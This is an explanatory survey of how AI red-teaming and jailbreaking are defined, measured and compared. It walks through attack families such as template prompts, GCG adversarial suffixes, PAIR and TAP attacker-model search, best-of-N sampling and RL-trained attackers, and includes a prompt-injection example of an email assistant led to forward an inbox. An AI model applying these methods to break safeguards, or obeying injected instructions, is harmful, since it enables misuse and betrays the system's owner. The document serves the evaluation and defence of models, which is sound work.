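# Comparing Jailbreaking and Red-Teaming Methods for AI Models

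## What jailbreaking and red teaming mean, and how an attack is scored

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. In artificial intelligence, the usual aim is to make a model do something its developer forbids, and an attack that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The targets are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and many add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns.

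Testers usually report how well these defences hold as a percentage, the attack success rate. Studies differ in the requests they test, the system they attack, the number of attempts they allow and the responses they count as a success. Any of these differences can produce a gap as large as 65% versus 40% between two attack methods, or 5% versus 50% between two models, so a higher rate in one study doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack or a less safe model.

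### Two borrowed words

The idea of appointing someone to play the enemy is centuries old, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to warfare and religion. The name comes from US military exercises in the 1960s, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security experts later adopted the term for authorised break-ins. A security red team imitates an intruder, commonly without warning the defenders, and may trick staff or enter a building as well as hack. In a penetration test, by contrast, experts look for holes in a system whose owner expects the test.

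"Jailbreak" may come from tools for escaping a "jail", a walled-off part of a Unix computer's file system. The word became common when iPhone owners began removing Apple's restrictions to install software Apple had not approved, and IBM's *AI jailbreak* traces how it then spread to AI. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually just finds a way of asking that gets a response the model would otherwise withhold. The analogy is loose because this leaves the model unchanged for the next user, whereas a jailbroken phone stays altered at least until its next update.

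### What the definitions let in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The 2023 US executive order on AI used the same wording but added dedicated teams, adversarial methods, and a list of flaws ranging from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse. Without these additions, the definition doesn't require an adversary, so it would cover an engineer working through a checklist. NIST's glossary cautions against treating its entries as "official" or "preferred".

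*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reserves the term "red teaming" for safety and security evaluation by third parties. This excludes the tests a developer's own staff run before a release, which NIST's wording covers.

The industry's definition is broad in a different way. *What is red teaming?* (October 2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, covers the whole system, including data, infrastructure and applications, and counts harmful capabilities and infrastructural threats as findings alongside harmful outputs. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) stays closest to the security tradition, defining red teaming as emulating real attacks on complete products, which goes beyond safety benchmarks that test a model alone. Most attack success rates in research papers come from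 tests closer to those benchmarks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it misleading to call all AI testing "red-teaming", and warns that without a common definition, a legal requirement to red-team would be wide open to interpretation.

Definitions of a jailbreak differ on both the means and the harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the defences of AI models, defines a jailbreak as "any technique that gets past these safeguards". The safeguards are technical measures against dangerous output, such as refusal training, filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI's own test is much narrower than this definition. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), excludes every attack that adapts to the target's responses.

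Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a narrower definition in its 2026 draft scheme for grading jailbreaks: "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can edit them to remove the refusals. FAR.AI's wording covers this technique because it gets past a safeguard, but Anthropic's does not because it involves no prompting. Anthropic also sets aside some successful tricks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It does not try to prevent this because it publishes those instructions itself. An earlier Anthropic description required that the input force a harmful response, which would exclude most such leaks anyway.

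0DIN, which pays bounties for reported attacks, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which refers to "prompt injections (aka jailbreaks)". NIST's *prompt injection* applies the term to attacks that exploit the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. For example, an assistant that handles email might open a stranger's message and follow instructions in it to forward the inbox. The harm is that the assistant obeys the wrong person, since its owner might ask it to forward email too. In a jailbreak, the user asks for something the developer forbids to everyone. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap because a chatbot's software joins the user's message to the developer's system prompt, but a model with no system prompt can also be jailbroken. An earlier NIST taxonomy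 placed jailbreaking under prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. A success rate that pools both kinds of attack therefore combines two different failures.

People who agree on the method may still disagree about which results count as a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies distinguishes a model saying something toxic once from what he calls a universal jailbreak, a reusable way to get harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. Both are called jailbreaks, and a tester who counts the first kind will report far more of them.

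### What red teams have done in practice

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what red teaming involves in practice. They examined six publicly reported exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by the risk they studied and the approach they took, and analysed public comments NIST had collected on red teaming.

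Some exercises had a specific purpose, such as Anthropic's search for national security risks, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Organisers hoped the general brief would lead testers to explore in many directions, but it did not always do so. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Specialists had looser limits, and two exercises went on for six or seven months before the model's release. Three of the six reports gave examples of the harmful behaviour. Every exercise exposed behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model.

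The papers also varied in the risks they covered. Feffer and colleagues counted 69 that dealt only with "dissentive" risks, those whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with "consentive" risks, which in their view no context can excuse, such as leaks of private data or the writing of vulnerable code. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. The boundary is less firm than they suggest. Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses, for example, includes developing exploits among the daily tasks of security professionals, so whether a response counts as a failure depends on who is asking. The assumed attacker also varied, from someone who can only type prompts to someone who can corrupt the training data or run copies of the model.

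Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". Their six cases rest on what companies chose to disclose by early 2024, so they are weak evidence of the quality of private work. They are stronger evidence that outsiders learn almost nothing about what anyone tried from a company's public claim that it red-teamed its model.

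### Three uses of an attack

Part of the confusion arises because testers want successful attacks for different reasons. One reason is to prove that a failure can happen. A single success is enough for this, and it hardly matters how many other attacks failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that an alleged jailbreak in a narrow area of cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to the model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of evidence an "existence proof" and see its value in revealing failures that nobody had thought to look for.

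Developers also need attacks to help them repair their models. While Microsoft was building Bing Chat, more than 50 of its specialists attacked the product in weekly rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the examples they found became seeds for larger test sets and guided the choice of defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of one. Google has argued that such fixes take long, cross-disciplinary effort, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of attacks. Either way, developers need the attack itself in detail, and preferably several attacks that expose different weaknesses, since a percentage is of little help in making repairs.

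The remaining use is to measure how often the target fails and compare that rate across targets or methods. Only this use needs comparable rates, so data that served the other two well can be useless for it. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from one of the crowdworker exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. A collection like that contains plenty of proof that the target can fail and plenty of material for repairs. However, the share of attacks that succeeded depends partly on which harms the workers chose to pursue, and people who want to finish quickly choose the easy ones.

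### From a request to a rate

A harmless example shows how the number is calculated. A publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot that answers questions about its books but is forbidden to reveal the culprit. For each of 20 novels, a tester writes a *request* that plainly asks who did it. The *target* is the chatbot together with its instructions and any filters. It refuses all 20 requests. The tester then rewords each request so that it seems to belong to an innocent task. Each rewording is an *attack*, and the *method* is the procedure that produces the rewordings, whether a person or a program carries it out. The tester sends each attack once and gets one response, which makes one *attempt* per request.

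Next someone has to say which responses count. The *success criterion* might be that a person who has not read the book could now name the culprit. Applying that by hand is slow, so the tester writes a short program that searches each response for the culprit's name. The program is the *judge*. It finds the name in 7 of the 20 responses, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 7/20, or 35%. In general, for $n$ requests,

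$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is a request in its plain form, $R_i$ is the response the attack obtained, and $J$ is 1 if the judge accepts the response as a success and 0 if it does not.

Even here, the judge's result may not match the criterion. A response that refuses to discuss whether the widow did it contains her name but reveals nothing, and a response can also identify her as the killer without using her name, by pointing to "the person who found the body."

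Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate normally counts requests, not attacks. Suppose a tester has one request for each of 20 novels and writes five rewordings of each request. If 15 of the 100 rewordings work, and they cover 12 of the novels, the usual figure is 12/20, or 60%, not 15%.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use measurement theory from the social sciences to define what an attack success rate measures. They start with a threat model, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The ideal success criterion, $s$, is the verdict an expert would reach by applying the rule without error. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ covers the full range of requests an attacker might make and gives each a weight. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ are the attacker's resources, information and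 constraints, including whether the attacker develops the attack on the target itself or transfers it from another model.

For the publisher, $\mathcal{D}$ could be the whole catalogue, weighted by how often readers ask about each book, and $\mathcal{C}$ could be a member of the public with a chat window and one try. With a single attempt per request, the quantity of interest is then

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(R; P) = 1 \,\big]$$

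the probability that an attack under those conditions obtains a true success on a request from that range. Nobody observes $\alpha$. The tester observes an ASR, in which 20 novels stand in for the catalogue and a name search stands in for the expert. The ASR is an estimate, and a comparison of two ASRs is an argument about two unseen values of $\alpha$.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that such an argument holds if it meets two requirements. It must make sense to compare the quantities behind the rates (they call this conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

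They explain the first with a clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on a new treatment are alive after three years. The difference is certain for these patients. Extending it to other patients takes a statistical inference, and calling the new treatment superior takes a further judgement that survival is the right measure, leaving aside side effects and cost. If the 65% had been alive after *two* years instead, the comparison would be invalid, and a larger trial would not fix it, because the two figures would measure survival over different periods. The shorter period would make the new treatment look better, since in any group at least as many people are alive after two years as after three. Extra attempts make an attack look better in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method could succeed on any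 of several hundred responses per request while its rival had a single response.

The second requirement can fail even when the two quantities match. The developer may not forbid the requests on the list, or the judge may err more often on one model's responses than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore consider a standard test procedure insufficient by itself, since the same judge, applied in the same way, can produce different rates for two equally safe models.

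A success criterion can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. They imagine a criterion under which an attack succeeds whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus", which a judge could apply without a mistake.

The distribution of requests, $\mathcal{D}$, is the hardest of the threat model's three parts to specify. No one has complete data on what attackers want, so in practice researchers have to decide which requests matter and how much. Two laboratories can decide differently and publish rates that can't be compared, even if both measure carefully. The framework provides no way to choose between their decisions, but under it each laboratory must state its choice publicly. The conditions also make methods hard to compare, because some methods need only a chat window and others need the model's weights.

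## What each kind of method assumes a valuable attack to be

Every attack method depends on a judgement about which attacks are worth finding. Anyone who writes a program to search for attacks has to specify what counts as a good one and when to stop searching, and competition organisers have to decide what earns a prize. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives this as a reason why methods are hard to compare, because they rest on "different implicit assumptions about what type of attacks are valuable to uncover".

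The methods fall into seven broad families. Each family's search goal, required access and stopping point show what its designers value and which failures they are likely to miss.

### Hand-written templates

A template is a fixed text with a gap for the request. Once someone has written it, anyone can fill the gap and send the result through an ordinary chat window. Authors have no formula to optimise, so they try different wordings and keep the ones that work. A test ends when the tester has used every template on the list. For example, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested three published sets of five to eight templates in *Fair ASR*, sending each template once per request.

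Templates appeal to attackers because one text serves many requests and takes no skill to use. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) lists earlier studies that sorted 448 handcrafted prompts, about 6,000 samples found in the wild and another 5,700 real jailbreaks. Few templates work on every model. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tested ten templates from a public website. The average success rate was 56% on the open model Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. These figures overstate how well a typical template works, because Chao and colleagues picked the ten most successful ones.

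Benchmarks have since adopted templates because a tester can send the same text to every model. Timm and colleagues took most of the techniques in their leaderboard from public sources. They divide an attack into a "core strategy", which carries the request, and "augmentations", which only strengthen it, and test combinations of the two. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts published attacks by how they get past a safeguard and includes at least one type from each of eight categories. It keeps the exact set of attacks secret. Both benchmarks prioritize covering known attacks rather than finding the single template that works most often.

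A list of known attacks covers only weaknesses that someone has already written up. Fixed templates are also easy to detect, as *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) points out, so a low success rate may only mean that the developer has learned to recognise the wording, not that the model is safe. Still, He and colleagues found that templates, though old, remain competitive with far more elaborate methods when every method gets the same number of attempts.

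### Gradient search over text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced the human author with an optimisation procedure called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the request as it is and adds a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It then swaps tokens in the added string to make the target more likely to begin its response by agreeing to help. The quantity it minimises is

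$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the request with the added string, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the chosen opening, $H$ tokens long. The loss is low when the model gives that opening a high probability.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the model's answer because a harmful request has many possible answers and they wanted one string that would work on many requests. The procedure needs the model's weights to calculate which swaps look promising. It runs for a set number of steps, even if an earlier string would already have worked. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps per request, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 250.

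For GCG, a valuable attack has a high success rate on a fixed list of harmful behaviours and transfers to other models. GCG obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. For transfer, a string was optimised on several open models at once and then tried on closed ones. The success rate reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

Much of the practical case for GCG depends on its strings transferring to closed models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals anyway. Later evidence for that transfer is weaker. Chao and colleagues, using different requests, a different judge and later versions of the models, found that strings developed on Vicuna worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, 4% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude.

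Another limitation is that the loss measures only the first few words of a response. A model can agree to help and then write nothing useful, so someone still has to judge the rest. The added strings also usually look like gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch and ordinary users would never type. Beutel and colleagues therefore set such attacks aside as unrealistic, though they consider them useful for understanding the limits of a model's robustness. *GPT-Red*, a later OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), likewise treats gradient search as a complement to its own method, which uses language models to write the attacks.

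### Search driven by another language model

Chao and colleagues wanted attacks that people could read and that did not need the target's weights. In their method, PAIR, one language model writes an attack, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. If the attack fails, the first model gets the result and tries again. For a request $P$, the goal is to

$$\text{find } x \ \text{ such that } \ J(R;P)=1, \quad R \sim T(x)$$

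where $x$ is the attack, $T$ is the target, and $R$ is a response sampled from it. The search ends at the first success or when it reaches a limit. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, for at most 90 responses per request.

Mehrotra and colleagues extended this into Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations, and a second model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The next round builds on the best of those that remain. Limiting the attacking model to one variation per round cut the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing the discarding step changed the success rate by no more than 12 percentage points but nearly doubled the number of queries needed.

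Methods such as PAIR and TAP value attacks that need few queries and little money. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. Chao and colleagues report that a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna costs under three cents on average, and that PAIR uses a few dozen queries, compared with about 256,000 per request for GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues also want attacks to be automatic, because anyone can then run them; readable, because readable text is harder to filter; and possible without the model's weights, because success then shows that keeping a model's details secret does not protect it.

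A search that stops at the first success doesn't show whether the target has one weakness or many, or whether the same attack would work again. It also counts all accepted responses equally, so a superficial answer ends the search just as an expert one would. A person still has to write each harmful request, and Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) object in *Rainbow Teaming* that this effort grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

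Papers also set different limits for the same method. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with three conversations of up to three rounds, a tenth of the original limit.

More recent work trains the attacking model instead of only instructing it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, on a scale they compare with OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. Its designers list three aims, none of which is part of PAIR's goal. The attacker should work on targets and situations it has not seen in training, avoid settling on a single style, and stay within the limits of a real adversary, who might control one web page but not the tool that fetches it. An attack that breaks those limits earns no reward.

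### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests how far an attacker can get by persistence alone. Its program makes random changes to the form of a request while keeping the meaning recognisable, and sends one variation after another until a response counts as harmful or it has sent $N$ variations. It needs neither the target model's weights nor an attacking model. With up to 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when asking once in plain words.

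Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with $N$ roughly according to

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. As $N$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. If the formula holds, a patient attacker eventually obtains everything on the list. Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 variations to predict those from 10,000 or 7,200, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The formula may be too neat. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and attributes one reported departure from it to the limited size of the datasets.

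This family of methods assumes that an attack needs to work only once, at low cost. A run of up to 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. This approach suits a defender who worries about persistent attackers, because it reveals rare failures in safeguards.

It is much less informative about why they fail. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful variations again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. They conclude that the method works by adding randomness to the input, not through any particular change. A developer who receives such an attack therefore has no specific trick to block. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a best-of-N figure is also meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness either in the attack or in the target and its defences. If a tester sends one fixed template to a target that always gives the same response,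 a hundred attempts provide no more information than one.

### Rewards for variety

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If only success is rewarded, training tends to reinforce the first attack that works and little else. In Beutel and colleagues' tests, an attacker trained this way succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical. A model given only an example, without this training, wrote varied attacks that succeeded 1% of the time.

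The problem persists. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs and rewarded the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacker kept only 61% to 63% of its original variety. Its first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, so anyone tracking only that rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of variety.

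Researchers have tried to build variety into the goal in several ways. Samvelyan and colleagues divide the space of attacks into a grid, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. For each cell $z$, their method Rainbow Teaming looks for

$$x_z^{*} = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x)=z} f(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the cell to which attack $x$ belongs and $f(x)$ is its effectiveness. A language model alters an existing attack to fit another cell, and a judge compares the two responses and keeps whichever attack drew the more unsafe one. The search doesn't end at the first success. It continues for a set number of rounds, 2,000 in the main experiment, and needs only the target's responses.

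After those rounds, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the grid worked on two Llama models. This rate counts attacks, one for each cell, whereas GCG's and PAIR's rates count requests from a list, so the 92% isn't comparable to TAP's 90%.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, do without a grid. They train an attacker $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

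Here $z$ is the text that prompts the attacker, $x$ is the attack it writes and $y$ is the target's response. $R(y)$ measures how toxic the response is. The second term penalises drift from a reference model's natural language, the third rewards randomness, and each $B_i$ rewards an attack for differing from earlier ones. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ balance these terms. Hong and colleagues wanted to find every prompt that draws an unwanted response, and they regard a method that finds only a few as an incomplete test. Their attacker has no list of requests. In one experiment it added a few words to the start of a film review, and it succeeded if a small model continued the text with something toxic.

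Beutel and colleagues instead begin with many specific goals, which a language model writes or extracts from older data, and multiply four rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{variety}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The attacker's reward multiplies four terms: success, closeness to an example attack for the goal, difference in style from the attacker's previous attempts, and brevity. A high score on one term therefore can't make up for a score near zero on another. The researchers included brevity partly because an attacker can look varied by padding its text, and partly because they think real people are more likely to stumble on short, simple attacks. The full method succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. It succeeded less often than the attacker trained on success alone, but its attacks were much more varied.

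All of these rewards miss kinds of variety that the designer did not define. For example, the search will not target long conversations if the grid has no column for them. An attacker can also score well on a measure of variety without varying its attacks much. Beutel and colleagues tried Hong and colleagues' reward and found the attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their good scores. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the same problem in prompt injection, where attackers earn the reward by rewording a few strategies.

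Later work pursues variety more directly. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several attacks in each cell of the grid instead of one. PIPETTE rewards the attacker for strategies it has not yet covered, but only when the attack succeeds. Coverage has also become an explicit aim in tests of AI agents, according to *AutoPI* (2026), which cites Google's Gemini 4. Google rewards new manipulation techniques in these tests but has not published how it categorizes them or how many it has covered.

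Success and variety can increase together. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, though the untrained model was slightly more varied than the best of them. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and caused others to collapse.

### Experts, competitions and bounties

Human testers can change their aim halfway through a conversation. A chemist who receives a vague answer can tell which missing detail matters and ask for it, and can recognise when a confident answer is wrong. No formula describes this search, but the organisers shape it by choosing the testers, their access and their instructions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats these choices as the main design decisions. OpenAI's first stated purpose for this work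 is to discover new risks. It also uses outside experts to look for gaps in existing defences and to supply material for later automated tests.

An expert exercise usually values severity and novelty, so one alarming conversation can justify weeks of work. In a competition where every success earns the same points, contestants do best by repeating whatever attack is easiest, much as the crowdworkers in Feffer and colleagues' cases did. A bounty that pays more for serious findings corrects this, but then whoever sets the prices decides what counts as serious.

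*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a contest in which 51% of the conversations relied on impersonation or fiction. Some participants succeeded by simply asking, without any technique. Contestants had neither the time nor the resources to produce optimised strings of the GCG kind, so their mix of tactics would be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker would do.

Expert work can't show how often a failure occurs, because nobody records a representative sample of attempts. It is also hard to tell how much of an attack's success depends on the person's skill. If a virologist needs six hours and a doctorate to obtain an answer, a novice with the transcript may not be able to repeat the attack on a related question.

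AI models have begun to outperform people on the parts of red-teaming that are easy to count. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red broke more scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest than the human contestants had. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack. But the comparison is based on the number of scenarios broken, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red would match experts at noticing dangers that no scenario covered.

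### Probing for harms nobody listed

Someone has to decide what counts as failure before using any of the formulas above, but broad probing leaves that open. Testers use the system as customers might, follow up on anything odd, and decide afterwards whether they have found a harm. They need no special access, and they stop when their time is up. Broad probing can find the unforeseen failures that Chouldechova and colleagues value, and it need not produce a rate.

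Under this method, the most valuable attacks are the most surprising ones. Suppose a chatbot gives sound medical advice to people who write formally and careless advice to people who write in dialect. Testing it with a list of forbidden requests would not reveal this, since the users ask for nothing forbidden. A tester who happens to compare the advice given to each group might notice the difference within an hour.

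Part of this exploration is now automatic. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how a model can brainstorm goals for an attacker, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, before a second model learns to achieve them. This produces a much longer list of goals with less effort, but each goal is still something that a language model already associates with misuse, so the dialect problem would probably not be on the list.

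Broad probing also provides no reassurance when testers find nothing. The system may be safe, or they may have looked in the wrong places, and they have no denominator for calculating the odds.

### Four attacks and five rankings

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of value. Suppose a panel has to rank four attacks.

- Attack A is a string of unreadable text that works on 90% of 100 listed requests to one open model.
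- Attack B is a fluent public template that works on 30% of the same requests across ten models.
- Attack C is an expert's long conversation, which yielded one expert-level answer to one of the requests.
- Attack D is an innocent question about combining two medicines, which draws dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses.

Suppose further work fills the gaps in these descriptions. A fails on the other nine models. The expert can repeat C on three of the ten models, and D's question goes wrong on five. A and B mostly produce material that any library holds, and A's responses often trail off after a promising start. Every day, ten people use A and 200 use B, each making a single request, while a million people ask D's question. C happens about once a year.

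| Ranked by | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | A (90%) | B (30%) | C (1%) | D (0.01%) |
| Transfer (models out of ten) | B (10) | D (5) | C (3) | A (1) |
| Severity of one success | C | D | B | A |
| Expected successes per day | D (100) | B (60) | A (9) | C (under 1) |
| Usefulness for repair | B | C | A | D |

The attacks rank in a different order in every row, and each comes first in at least one. A comes first only by ASR, the figure that papers most often report. D is last by ASR because it produces a dangerous answer only once in 10,000 uses, but first by frequency because a million uses a day produce 100 dangerous answers. An ordinary benchmark would leave D out, since its question isn't a forbidden request.

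C ranks worst in the severity row because its answer could help someone harm many people, while D's advice might kill the person who asked. The row doesn't account for how often either happens, so a panel that multiplied severity by frequency might well put D first.

The ranking in the last row depends on who is doing the repairs. B comes first because engineers can read it, write variations and train against them on all ten models. C exposes a weakness that short tests miss, but it is only one example. The obvious remedy for A is a filter for unreadable text, but anyone who runs their own copy of an open model can remove the filter. D comes last because the developer can barely tell whether a repair has worked. If the model still failed at a rate of one in 10,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 responses, so a convincing test needs at least 30,000. A developer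 who had already dealt with B's template would reasonably rank C first.

### The case for several aims

To combine the table's results into one overall score, the panel would have to decide how many of D's bad answers equal one of C's, and people with different responsibilities will disagree about that for good reasons. An official worried about biological weapons needs to know about C even if it happens once a year. The maker of a medical chatbot has more to fear from D. A company choosing between two models wants a rate on a fixed list, and an engineer about to retrain a model wants many varied attacks. Wallace and colleagues want variety for this purpose, because a varied attacker lets them put a lot of computation into training without building many specialised attackers.

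Even within OpenAI, the preferred attack can change with how the model is used. Beutel and colleagues cut the reward for long attacks because they wanted ones that real people might discover, a sensible choice for a chatbot that millions of people try to break for fun. Two years later, Wallace and colleagues were working on the risks to an agent that reads web pages written by criminals, so they welcomed very complex attacks as long as a real adversary could have placed them.

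So there is a good case for using many methods, and none for insisting that they all pursue one aim. The usual reply is that researchers must then state their aim, preferably before they have the results. Otherwise the inventor of almost any method can pick the row of the table in which it scores best, and the claim "our attack is better" would be true of A, B, C and D.

The reward a program receives may differ from its stated aim, so the aim alone doesn't show what the method treats as a valuable attack. For example, the aim of "diverse and effective" attacks doesn't predict the scores Beutel and colleagues found when they tested the same attackers in two ways. The attacker trained on success alone scored 96% on a general test of whether the response was unsafe, but zero on a test of whether the response met the specific goal. Their own attackers scored only 3% to 15% on the second test,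 since they too had mostly learned to satisfy the general one.

Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model covers only success on single requests. Novelty and variety are properties of a whole collection of attacks, so researchers who value them have to say so separately and explain how they measured them.

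## Which requests are tested, and against what system

The choice of requests and target can determine much of an attack's success rate, independently of the attack method. Requests that the target would have granted anyway count as successes, and requests that a filter blocks before the model reads them count as failures.

### Requests that nobody had forbidden

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods on eight models. They wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues later audited the list because so many of the unmodified requests had succeeded. The baseline success rate, without any attack, ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In a few categories, including adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

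The list of requests suggests that many of them were harmless, rather than that the models were very unsafe. One is about how adult content creators manage their online presence, and another is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate any provider's policy under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues then examined each of the ten requests labelled "political activities". OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Complying with one request, about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly have broken this rule. Seven requests were borderline and two did not break the rule. Most of the ten begin with "Can you" or "Could you" and name no candidate, issue or group of voters, so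 a model can truthfully say yes without producing anything forbidden. Llama 3 treated one request for campaign materials aimed at various demographic groups as a marketing request and asked for more details.

Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because the test lacked content validity, meaning its items did not represent the subject it was supposed to test. A driving exam made up of questions about car insurance would have the same flaw, even if the examiner graded every answer correctly. A jailbreak test is supposed to cover what the developer forbids, and a list of permitted questions mostly measures how often a model answers questions it is allowed to answer.

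A high baseline also distorts comparisons between methods. An attack that scores 60% on a list with a 52% baseline has a net gain of eight percentage points, while the same score on a list with a baseline of zero is a gain of 60 points. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a list may pair a novice test on adult content with a graduate-level test on hate speech, so a gap between the two success rates would reflect the difficulty of the requests.

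Their verdicts are one team's reading of one policy, and other readers might decide that some of the seven borderline requests clearly violate it or clearly don't. Having so many borderline requests is a problem for the list because the rate then depends on how the judge reads the policy.

### AdvBench and its 50-request subset

A list can have a baseline near zero and still be a poor sample of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, alongside GCG in 2023. They wrote 50 by hand, then repeatedly showed five of these to an uncensored language model and had it write ten more.

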